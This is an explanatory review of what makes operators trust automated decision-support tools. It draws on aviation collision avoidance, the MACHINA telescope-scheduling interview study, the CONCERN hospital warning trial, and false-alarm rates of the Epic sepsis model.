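# What makes operators trust automated decision-support tools in high-stakes teams

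## What trust in a decision-support tool means

A decision-support tool is software that alerts, ranks, predicts or proposes a plan while a person can still accept, change or reject the advice. Such tools warn airline pilots of possible collisions, flag hospital patients who are getting worse, route trains, schedule telescopes and sift intelligence reports. The operator is the person, such as a pilot, nurse or analyst, who uses the advice and is responsible for the result. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to explain why operators follow some advice and disregard the rest, and trust has become a central part of the explanation.

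Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other at right angles, at the same height, near Lake Constance in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend, and they obeyed within seven seconds. Then the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit advised them to climb. One of the crew pointed this out, but another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller repeated the instruction seven seconds after the system's advice, which may have settled the matter, according to Learmount's account of the investigation in the aviation magazine FlightGlobal. The crew also did not follow a second, stronger instruction from the system to climb. Meanwhile, the cargo plane's crew had obeyed their own system, which advised them to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the airliner's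 system first advised its crew to climb. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Of these, 69 were on the airliner, according to the US regulator's account (FAA, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*).

The evidence does not establish that this was a failure of trust in the tool. The recorders captured what the crew did and said, not what they thought of the system, and a controller with the authority to give orders was contradicting it over the radio. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as insisting that the system's design requires pilots to follow its advice, even against a controller's instruction. Yet according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators also found the international rules ambiguous on how pilots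 should react, and they criticised the Swiss air traffic service more widely than anyone else.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance because people's use of advice doesn't always match what they think of its source. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the field's most cited definitions of trust: the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the act of using that help. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to set it up, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in their own skill, since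 those who trust themselves more than the machine tend to do the job by hand.

People can also rely on advice more than their stated trust suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but shifted their judgements about as much in response to either.

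Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on a computer, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust needs a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be right but point out that it leaves the psychological question open, because people may treat a machine as something they can trust whether or not they should. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This psychological sense of trust is enough for explaining what operators do.

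Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do in the situation at hand. Too much trust leads to misuse, which is relying on a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Lee and See, who cite the case, describe a loop that makes such errors likely, in which operators check a trusted tool less often, miss its occasional faults, and so come to trust it more. Too little trust leads to disuse, which is rejecting a tool that works. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 field study of paper mills, where some operators refused automated controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit. One operator whom Zuboff interviewed had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy at a distance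 from both. From his side the unease was reasonable, because the new system had taken away the evidence he knew how to read.

Calibration also depends on whether trust matches the tool's performance in each situation, not only on average. Suppose a scheduling tool plans well on clear nights and badly when the weather is worsening. An operator who trusts it moderately every night will trust it too little on clear nights and too much when the weather worsens. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which trust follows the particular function of the tool and the conditions of the moment. They use "resolution" for the degree to which a large change in the tool's capability produces a similarly large change in trust.

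Researchers have not agreed on one definition of trust. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report that researchers confuse "appropriate trust" with "appropriate reliance", often because they don't clearly understand how each term is defined. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, cited in the review, shows why the difference matters. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

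Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) supports this point with conflicting experimental results. If the operator and the tool tend to fail on the same cases, knowing exactly when to doubt the tool does not help, because the operator's own judgement is no better on them. It can also make sense to rely on a tool that does a task worse than the operator would, if that frees the operator for something more important. Measures of sound reliance therefore have to cover the work as a whole.

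### From trust in colleagues to trust in machines

Much of this thinking began with studies of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness is closer to an intention, one step further along the chain than the attitude Lee and See describe. In Mayer and colleagues' model, ability, benevolence and integrity make the other party seem worth the risk.

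Ability is the set of skills that let someone have influence in a particular domain. Because it is specific to that domain, a company may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but keep them away from an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other person wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone can be consistent and still lack integrity, because they may be consistently self-serving.

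Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. The employee might hesitate to confess a mistake even to a mentor with thorough knowledge of the profession and a spotless reputation, because a mentor with no attachment to the employee could use the confession in the company's interest. A kind mentor who does not understand how the company works could wreck the employee's career while trying to help. A perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues leave open how low each can fall before it does.

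In the model, people also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. They act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation, so the same level of trust can lead someone to delegate a routine task but keep a dangerous one. The outcome then affects how able, benevolent and honest the other party seems. The model also separates trust from prediction, a distinction that is easy to forget with software. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the reaction but won't trust the manager enough to bring any.

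Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, so it does not readily apply to a machine. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines by considering the kinds of information an operator has about a tool. Performance is what the tool does and how reliably, and corresponds to ability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it, and corresponds to benevolence. On this account, a machine has no intentions of its own but reflects those of its designers, and an operator who learns what they were can judge whether they fit the job.

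Lee and See noted limits to the comparison between trust in automation and trust between people, which runs both ways, with each party caring how the other sees them. In a laboratory experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust was more closely tied to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought their partner was human, the decision also depended on how they believed others saw them. The experimenters suggested that this is because people share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they use a machine, which is directly relevant to operators because they answer for the result.

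People's trust in AI systems is influenced by whether they perceive good intentions and principled behaviour, more for some systems than for others, and performance is a strong predictor throughout. This newer evidence, brought together by Everett and colleagues, counts against the argument in Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* (2023) that benevolence and integrity play no part in trust in machines, leaving ability and predictability. Dreslin and Baweja reviewed three earlier studies and analysed comments from eight laboratory employees on a language model's answers, which cannot settle the question. Researchers have reworded the 1995 grounds to suit machines, but few have been able to do without something like them.

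### The person, the situation and experience of the tool

Two operators with the same tool and the same training can trust it to very different degrees. Later reviews explain this by distinguishing dispositional trust, which comes from the person; situational trust, which depends on the task and its setting; and learned trust, which comes from past experience and from using the tool. Anything that raises or lowers trust in one of these ways is a trust factor, which the research literature calls an "antecedent of trust".

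People who readily trust other people also tend to trust automation, but the link is moderate. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England and smaller ones in Germany and Singapore. They also cite a review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, with the warning that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust.

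The same error can reduce trust more in one situation than in another. Researchers testing a navigation aid for drivers in 1997 found that drivers lost more trust in it when it made mistakes in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. In the familiar city, they were confident in their own route and could do without the aid. For the same reason, a wrong prediction may reduce a consultant's trust in a tool more than a newly qualified doctor's.

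Trust in a tool often develops in the reverse order of trust in a colleague. People tend to watch a new colleague first and develop faith later. A new tool has no track record, only a statement of what it is for, and in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who read such a description began with high trust in the machine's purpose. Small differences between operators can then grow, because one who tries the tool and sees it work trusts it more, while another who carries on by hand learns nothing about it. Lee and See note that this problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, because operators can't watch it work without handing over control. Advice is easier to test, because an operator can read it, ignore it and later compare it with what happened, provided someone keeps track.

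### What a team adds

The 1995 model has one truster and one trustee, but high-stakes work seldom involves only two parties. A hospital alert, for example, might go to a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor, who decides whether to treat. The doctor may never see the screen. The National Academies call such people passive users, meaning that the technology mediates or interrupts their dealings with others. They report that trust in a technology affects passive users as well as those who operate it. Passive users get much of what they know about the tool from its reputation and from what other people say about it.

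When a tool's advice passes through several people, they have to judge whether each other's trust in the tool is justified, which a lone operator never has to do. Lee and See called this "meta trust" in 2004 and remarked that nobody had yet studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation. In the collision near Lake Constance, the cargo crew descended exactly as their system advised, but this was safe only if the other crew also followed their own system's advice. Reliance on a tool can also endanger people outside the group. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes how US soldiers failed to veto engagements that the Patriot air-defence system had begun automatically. The missiles killed British and American pilots in 2003, who had no say in how far anyone trusted the system.

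The meaning of "trust" is also less clear in teams. Cohen and colleagues find that researchers use "team trust" to mean both one member's trust in the team as a whole and a pattern of trust that emerges as members deal with each other. Behaviour doesn't settle which kind of trust is present, either. Someone who carries out a decision that the team reached with a tool's help may trust the tool, trust the colleague who vouched for it, or just not want to be the one who objects.

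### The kinds of evidence

Interviews about a planned tool can reveal what operators hope and fear before they use it, but not what they will do once it arrives. Asking operators to recount a real incident in which they gained or lost trust ties their answers to events and preserves the order of those events, though people remember dramatic cases best and describe them with hindsight. Interviews with users of a deployed tool also cover routine use, but may miss people who have stopped using it. Observation records reliance as it happens. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed rail signallers, but a signaller who leaves the automation alone may trust it or may be busy, so the observer still has to ask.

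Surveys reach many people and show how their attitudes vary. A global survey of 48,340 people, cited by Everett and colleagues, found that people were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in human resources, which is a good reason to doubt any single figure for "trust in AI". Questionnaires also often mix a person's trust in a system with their estimate of its reliability.

Experiments are the best way to find out whether a factor causes a change in trust, because the experimenter can vary that factor and hold the others constant. But most experiments use a simplified version of a real system, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no laboratory can realistically or ethically recreate the danger of combat. This is a serious limitation when the definition of trust includes the possibility of harm. Laboratory results can still be useful. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that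 people doing several tasks at once overlooked failures in a highly reliable automated system. Critics could attribute this to inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of faults, but in later experiments with rare faults, experienced pilots missed the failures too.

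## How operator interviews are turned into trust factors

Researchers identify trust factors by interpreting what operators tell them in interviews about their work. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) did this in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* for MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. They published enough of their reasoning for a reader to trace how one operator's remark led to a trust factor.

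### How MACHINA builds a schedule

The Space Force keeps a catalogue of satellites and debris, and has to observe each object from time to time to keep its recorded orbit up to date. For objects in high orbits it relies mainly on ground telescopes, each of which sees only a small patch of sky at once. The same telescopes also have to search for new objects, watch the surroundings of important satellites and follow anything that manoeuvres, so these tasks compete for telescope time.

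An operator gives MACHINA an objective, which is a broad aim such as maintaining the catalogue, with a start time, an end time and a priority. MACHINA breaks the objective into intents, which specify a target and the constraints on observing it. From the intents it generates collection requests, each for a particular telescope and target. A scheduler then fits the requests into a plan and sends them to the telescopes. For example, an objective to track one high-orbit satellite overnight might become a dozen requests to telescopes in Hawaii and Colorado, each timed for when the satellite is in view.

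The scheduler looks for the plan that scores highest on a reward function, an adjustable formula for what counts as good observing. It can't guarantee the best plan because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method reliably finds the best answer in a practical time once the network is large. Researchers also haven't agreed on a single measure of how good a schedule is. Operators therefore have no correct answer to compare the plan with. They know what they asked for and can find out later which observations failed, but several automatic steps take place between the request and the observations.

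MACHINA is a decision-support tool only while a person can change the schedule before the telescopes carry it out. One interviewee wanted to keep that final approval.

### The interviews

Fitzgerald and colleagues used cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods for learning how experts notice, judge and decide in their work. Experts often describe their jobs in generalities, so the interviewer asks for a real example and then asks what made it difficult.

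McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, developed an interview method called the Human-Machine Teaming Knowledge Audit at the US research organisation MITRE. They started from the complaint, made in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017), that people who acquire military systems were not systematically applying what researchers had learned about automation. The MITRE team sorted that research into ten themes and wrote interview questions for them. The themes include observability (whether operators can see what the tool is doing), predictability (whether they can tell what it will do next), directability (whether they can redirect it), common ground and calibrated trust.

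Interviewers ask experts about events, such as a time when they were confused about what their system was doing, and about wishes, such as what they would not want a digital team member to do.

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed people from three groups:

- User-developers, who test new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. The three who took part had between nine months and four years of experience.
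- Members of a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, who watch for threats to important US and allied satellites. Their work changes quickly, and they would give MACHINA objectives and intents. The experience listed for this group ranges from three to 14 years.
- An operator from GEODSS, an existing global network of telescopes for deep space, who had 40 years of experience.

Each interview lasted 60 minutes and took place in person or by video call. One researcher asked most of the questions while two others took notes. The interviewer asked about the person's job and its hardest parts, introduced MACHINA, asked about a time the person had to improvise, and then went through the audit. For the squadron, the "past and future" questions covered whether the job involved anticipating events, what historical information this required, how much missions varied, and whether people set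 automatic alerts.

None of the interview questions that Fitzgerald and colleagues published mentions trust. Operators therefore don't have to theorise about their own attitudes, which people do badly, but the researchers have to connect the answers to trust themselves.

### From notes to requirements

At least two researchers independently read the notes from each interview and picked out "cognitive requirements", meaning mental tasks or difficulties that the operator and the software must handle together. They linked each requirement to one or more of the audit's themes. All three researchers then independently assigned the requirements to trust factors and met to settle their differences. They ended up with 22 requirements.

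One interviewee wanted help telling real manoeuvres from noise in the data, and said the current system would give the wrong result if two objects swapped places between observations. Another said operators would want to know an object's past manoeuvres and when it was last observed, partly to avoid observing it more often than necessary.

The researchers took three trust factors (ability, benevolence and integrity) from the 1995 model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman and reworded them for software. They then added a fourth, task assignment.

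| Factor | Mayer and colleagues, for people | Fitzgerald and colleagues, for software |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skills and competencies that give someone influence in a particular domain | Can the software do what I need it to do? |
| Benevolence | How far the truster believes the other party wants to do them good | Do the software and the operator share an awareness of the situation and work through the problem together? |
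| Integrity | The truster's perception that the other party keeps to acceptable principles | Does the software perform as people expect? |
| Task assignment | No equivalent | Are people willing to hand this task over to AI? |

Ability changes least. Benevolence no longer involves good will and becomes a kind of competence at the mission as a whole. Integrity now requires only consistency, which was not enough in the 1995 model. Under the new definition, a scheduler that always put one unit's requests last would have integrity as soon as operators had learned to expect it. The researchers' own examples keep some of the older meaning, though. They want to show operators the reasons behind a schedule, partly so that operators can check whether it respects their priorities, which depends on the rules the software follows as well as on its consistency.

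Task assignment is a trust factor that depends more on the job than on the tool. It covers work that people think software should not do without human approval, for cultural or ethical reasons, however well the software might do it. Interviewees gave the example of setting priorities. The researchers took this factor from earlier work on human-machine teams, citing a 2023 study by Lyons, Hamdan and Vo about a robot partner that did something unexpected.

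All four factors therefore came from earlier research, and the coding had no obvious place for a fifth. The interviews supplied the details of each factor, such as what ability or integrity would mean for someone who schedules telescopes.

### The request for a preview

One interviewee asked for "a preview button or predict button" that would display the tentative schedule and play it forward, because "75 of those fails" had various causes that users could not see. It is unclear whether this meant 75 failures or 75 per cent of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues do not identify the speaker, but someone who talks about "the users" in the third person may well be a user-developer, whose job includes recording why intents fail.

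The researchers filed the remark under "past and future" and turned it into a requirement that operators be able to ask "what if" about possible courses of action, using a "Dynamic Scheduler View". They linked the requirement to two themes, predictability and exploring the solution space (comparing possible plans). They gave the scheduler view as an example of support for integrity, because playing a schedule forward would help users form accurate expectations of MACHINA.

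Each step is reasonable, but the meaning changes along the way. The interviewee asked to see one tentative schedule, while the requirement is for a way to try out several, which takes more ambitious software. The complaint was about hidden causes of failure, but a preview can show only predictable causes, such as planned maintenance or forecast cloud, and not an unexpected telescope breakdown.

The link to trust is even weaker. The interviewee might have wanted a preview just to waste fewer observations, in which case the remark fits ability at least as well as integrity. Fitzgerald and colleagues also write that "what-if" tools support "collaborative joint cognition", a phrase from their definition of benevolence. The remark could therefore arguably go under three of the four factors.

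It is also unclear what supporting trust would mean here. If the preview showed that tonight's plan would miss an important satellite, the operator should trust that plan less, and the preview would have made the operator's trust better calibrated by lowering it.

In a group interview, four of the squadron's members developed the idea by drawing the display they wanted on a whiteboard. It had a timeline that operators could scroll back to see past observations, green for successful and red for missed, or forward to see planned ones. In the researchers' later version, clicking on an object would open a window showing the telescope site, its local time and weather, and the object's usual behaviour. The members also explained that missed observations are routine and can often wait until the next scheduled one, so they wanted to choose which objects were critical enough for an alert. A developer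 who didn't know this might have built an alarm for every miss. These details are more useful to a software designer than the finding that a preview supports integrity.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

The number of participants is unclear. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that they interviewed three user-developers, four future users from the squadron and one GEODSS operator, for a total of eight. But their participant table lists seven people, with only three from the squadron, and their description of three individual interviews and a group of four also adds up to seven. The difference of one person hardly matters. The group interview matters more, because about half the sample could hear each other's answers before giving their own. The squadron's building also did not allow recording, so the only record of its members' answers is handwritten notes.

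McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. The user-developers and the squadron barely meet that standard. GEODSS falls short with a single representative, who has 40 years in the field and may not be typical of the people who will use MACHINA there.

The interviews were also short. McDermott and colleagues allow 90 minutes, 60 of them for the audit, and suggest dropping the question about a past event if the expert has only an hour. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept that question but published no incident in which anyone gained or lost trust in a tool. The closest is an operator's description of a missed satellite detection, but the discussion that follows is about how MACHINA should respond.

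The coding is hard to check. McDermott and colleagues say that researchers doing formal studies normally report how often their coders agreed, although teams writing software requirements seldom have time for it. Fitzgerald and colleagues had several coders but reported no agreement rate. An agreement rate would have been useful because the preview could plausibly go under three factors. They also present only seven of the 22 requirements with quotations, so a reader can't count how many belonged to each factor.

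The most serious limitation is that the researchers did not measure trust. They gave no trust questionnaire and did not observe whether anyone followed MACHINA's schedules. Most participants couldn't have followed them, because they were future users of a system still in beta testing. Fitzgerald and colleagues' claim that features which help operators work efficiently "promote trust" is therefore a prediction. It is a sensible prediction, but Bauhs and Cooke's experiment showed that helping people to judge a tool does not always change how they use it.

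The study was not fully independent of the system. Fletcher, one of the study's four authors, had also co-written the 2024 paper describing how MACHINA works, and the MACHINA team arranged access to the developers and users. The study's conclusion that MACHINA's developers "have worked closely with future users" would be more convincing if it came from an outsider.

The interviews are still useful. One experienced operator is enough to show that a problem exists, and the story of two objects swapping places during a gap in observation is good evidence of a weakness that developers should investigate. A trust questionnaire would not have uncovered it, because the person writing the questions would have needed to know about the problem already. The interviews were also well timed, since the developers were still deciding on much of the interface.

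The study cannot show how common these needs are, which factor matters most, or whether a given feature would change anyone's trust, but it does suggest experiments that could. For example, researchers could give operators a mixture of good and bad schedules, let only some of them use a preview, and record whether those operators corrected more of the bad schedules while leaving the good ones alone.

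### MACHINA since the interviews

Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviewing each user group again as MACHINA came into service, to find out where it failed. Nobody appears to have published such interviews. Later publications describe the software and its connections to other systems, though some are relevant to what the operators asked for.

In *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability* (2025), Harris, Cabello and colleagues described MACHINA as operational and tested it in ten simulated launches of an anti-satellite weapon, using the same software that runs on real telescopes. MACHINA scheduled its first observation after about eight minutes on average, and about 62 observations over each run of roughly ten hours. The scheduling succeeded, but the system obtained no usable observations of the weapon in low orbit, because the weapon moved too fast for the software to pick out the background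 stars it needed to work out the weapon's position. In nine of the ten runs, the first estimate of the weapon's path was also too poor for telescopes at other sites to rely on.

This result complicates the case for a preview, because an operator who relied on a timeline showing all 62 observations would have expected data that never came. To help operators calibrate their trust, a preview would have to show how likely each observation is to produce usable data. Harris and colleagues use their simulator to run "what-if" scenarios, but they built it for developers and analysts and do not report giving operators the preview.

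In June 2025, Joint Commercial Operations, a military organisation that monitors satellites using commercial sensors, was still developing and testing MACHINA for directing sensors in response to events. According to its *JCO Mission Gaps* (2025), the main obstacle was assembling a network of sensors that the organisation could both direct and afford. An organisation can therefore be slow to use a tool for reasons unrelated to trust.

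The same document lists what its operators still lacked, including a display of which sensors were available. Joint Commercial Operations wanted one with a map, cloud forecasts, and a timeline of when each sensor could see a given object and how likely it was to get an observation. This closely resembles the squadron's whiteboard drawing and comes from an organisation outside the three groups interviewed, so it strengthens the evidence that operators need this information. However, Joint Commercial Operations wanted the display for planning observations, so the request is not evidence about whether having this information would change operators' trust.

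Engineers have also begun connecting MACHINA to telescopes in space. In *SDA with the PTD-R and GEOstare SV2 Nano-Satellites* (2025), De Vries, Golovich and colleagues describe a scheduling system that can turn MACHINA's requests into commands for two small satellites. A person still checks the commands before they go up and the images that come back, although the engineers suggest that people could eventually just monitor the process. They did not study why the checks remain. The reason could be distrust of the software or ordinary caution about commanding a spacecraft.

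## Accuracy, false alarms and trust over years of use

Telescope operators who use MACHINA can at least find out later which observations failed. In other work, operators often wait a long time to learn whether the tool was right, or never learn. A nurse's shift may end before a flagged patient gets worse or recovers. If a doctor treats the patient because of the warning and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false. Operators still have to judge how competent the tool is, and the most readily available evidence is their own opinion of the case.

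### Agreement as a test of competence

Clinicians judged a tool called CONCERN largely in this way. It predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate and marks each patient on the ward list with a green, yellow or red circle for low, increased or high risk. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians (eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant) at two US hospitals who had worked with the tool for one to six months. They trusted it more when the colour matched their own impression of the patient, and many trusted it less when it didn't. One nurse expected to lose trust in it if a patient who seemed worrying was marked green. The physician assistant said that colleagues noticed the scores but didn't discuss them, because the scores sometimes didn't match how a patient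 was doing. Nobody asked for a figure for the tool's accuracy, but when the interviewer raised the idea, clinicians said one would be helpful.

Agreement with the clinician is a poor test of a tool because a tool adds most when it is right and the clinician is wrong. At the time, the clinician sees only a disagreement and can't tell it from a mistake by the tool. A tool that only repeated the clinician's opinion would pass the test every time and be worthless. If the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, their agreement raises the clinician's trust in the tool when that trust should fall.

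Suppose, for example, that a nurse judges 90 patients in 100 correctly, a tool judges 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients. The nurse will be right about 18 of those and the tool about eight, so in any one disagreement the nurse has good reason to favour their own judgement. But those eight are most of the ten patients the nurse misjudged, so a nurse who learns from the disagreements to ignore the tool loses nearly all the help it could provide.

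With CONCERN, agreement is even weaker evidence, because the tool bases its predictions on the nurses' own record-keeping. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more notes, and the software looks for these patterns. When a worried nurse then sees the circle turn red, the change partly reflects their own worry. Some nurses had also changed how they kept records, or said they would, to make the score reflect their view of the patient. The score is more independent for a doctor, since it conveys nurses' concern that the doctor may not have heard about. One doctor liked CONCERN for this reason, having learned in training to be concerned whenever the nurses were.

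Disagreement did less damage to trust among clinicians who treated the score as one piece of information among many, because a wrong colour caused them few problems. This is a sensible way to use such a tool, but it means that the clinicians most forgiving of CONCERN were those who relied on it least.

Fourteen of the 17 clinicians came from one of the two hospitals, and none worked in intensive care. They knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made their comments more favourable. They described how they thought agreement affected their trust, but nobody measured whether their trust rose and fell with the colours.

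### What the CONCERN trial found

A randomised trial has since tested whether CONCERN helps patients. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 74 wards and intensive care units at four US hospitals into two groups, and staff could see the scores in only one. The trial lasted a year at each site, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

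Where staff saw the scores, 181 patients died, compared with 265 where they didn't. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower when staff saw the scores. Patients whose staff saw the scores also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173, and had a 7.5 per cent lower risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were 24.9 per cent more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier rescue. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

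The fall in deaths may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event, so it would not have counted the death of someone who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and then died there. The group with CONCERN had 128 more patients with such a transfer, so the analysis could have left out a few deaths in that group.

Even if this benefit is taken at face value, no clinician could have seen it from the ward. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55 per cent with the scores and 0.95 per cent without, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. A nurse who cared for 250 patients would not know which one the scores had saved. Clinicians in the earlier interviews seem to have understood this, because several wanted published evidence as well as colleagues' accounts of patients the tool had helped. One doctor said a peer-reviewed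 study would make them more inclined to use it.

The trial did not measure trust, however, so it can't show that staff followed the scores because they trusted them. They may have checked a patient with a yellow circle because it was easy. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of trials, points out that the benefit of such systems may depend on how staff communicate and respond to a risk as well as on how accurately the software detects it. Another hospital could therefore install an equally accurate tool and benefit much less from it.

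### Why most alerts are false

Operators who keep track of a tool's alerts will often find that most are wrong, which can happen even with a good tool. For example, if 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a tool that correctly flags 80 per cent of those patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
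|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, or 14 per cent. False alerts outnumber true ones because the tool has 980 chances to raise a false alarm and only 20 to raise a true one. The tool is still useful, because a flagged patient is seven times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient, and an unflagged one has less than a one in 200 chance of deteriorating. An alert is therefore a good reason to go and check on the patient, while the absence of one is mildly reassuring.

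The same tool can be more trustworthy on one ward than on another. If 10 per cent of patients on a ward for sicker people were going to deteriorate, 80 of the tool's 170 alerts, or 47 per cent, would be true. Nurses on the two wards could therefore reach opposite opinions of the tool, and both could be right for their own patients.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the tool miss more patients. Suppose the hospital raises it so that the tool wrongly flags only 5 per cent of stable patients but catches only 60 per cent of the others. Alerts fall from 114 to 61, but still only 12 of them, about one in five, are true, and the number of missed patients rises from four to eight. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed patient suffers and what else the staff could do with the time saved on alerts.

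These invented figures are close to those of a real tool. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, supplies a model that warns of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in 2024. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of them. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62 per cent of these cases, and 14.5 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. The hospitals had hidden the scores from staff, so no doctor could have acted on a warning, prevented sepsis and thereby made a correct alert look false.

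But the six-to-one ratio counts patients, whereas staff deal with alerts. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one stable patient can set it off repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4 per cent of the positive results were true, or 24 false for each true one. Both figures are correct, but staff who read the first in a report and then work with the second will feel misled. A hospital that wants its staff to have calibrated trust should probably tell them the figure they will experience.

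### What users of the Epic alert report

Some users liked the first version of the model even though it was less accurate. For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five nurses and five doctors in specialist training at a Chicago hospital between September and November 2023. Six of the ten had a positive view of the system, two were neutral and two, both doctors, were negative. Interviewees praised the colours, the way the system drew attention to urgent cases and the option of ordering laboratory tests directly from the alert. People can value these features even in a system that is often wrong, so those who like the Epic system do not necessarily think it predicts sepsis well.

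People's opinions of the alert varied more with how often they saw it than with anything else recorded about them. All five who saw it once a day or less were positive, but only one of the five who saw it several times a day was. Owoyemi and colleagues also report that experienced clinicians were more negative, but their figures give little support for this: four of the six people with up to two years' practice were positive, as were two of the four with more. A sample of ten people can't establish a cause for either pattern. Those who saw the alert most may have worked where it was least useful, such as on wards for patients recovering from surgery, where staff found the alerts predictable.

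Clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment of the patient. They also dismissed alerts about patients already under investigation for sepsis, because these added no new information. An alert could therefore change what happened only if the clinician had not yet formed an opinion or was willing to reconsider one. Clinicians dismissed other alerts because they arrived during urgent work or went to someone who was not responsible for the patient.

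A larger survey, published in January 2026, found the same two complaints. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 trainee doctors at an academic health system rated both their sepsis alert and its accompanying advice screen as unhelpful. Of the 67 who found fault with at least one of them, 74.6 per cent said the tools often reacted to patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 68.7 per cent said alerts were redundant because the right orders were already in place. The trainees themselves judged which patients clearly did not have sepsis, and some of those patients may have been worth a second look.

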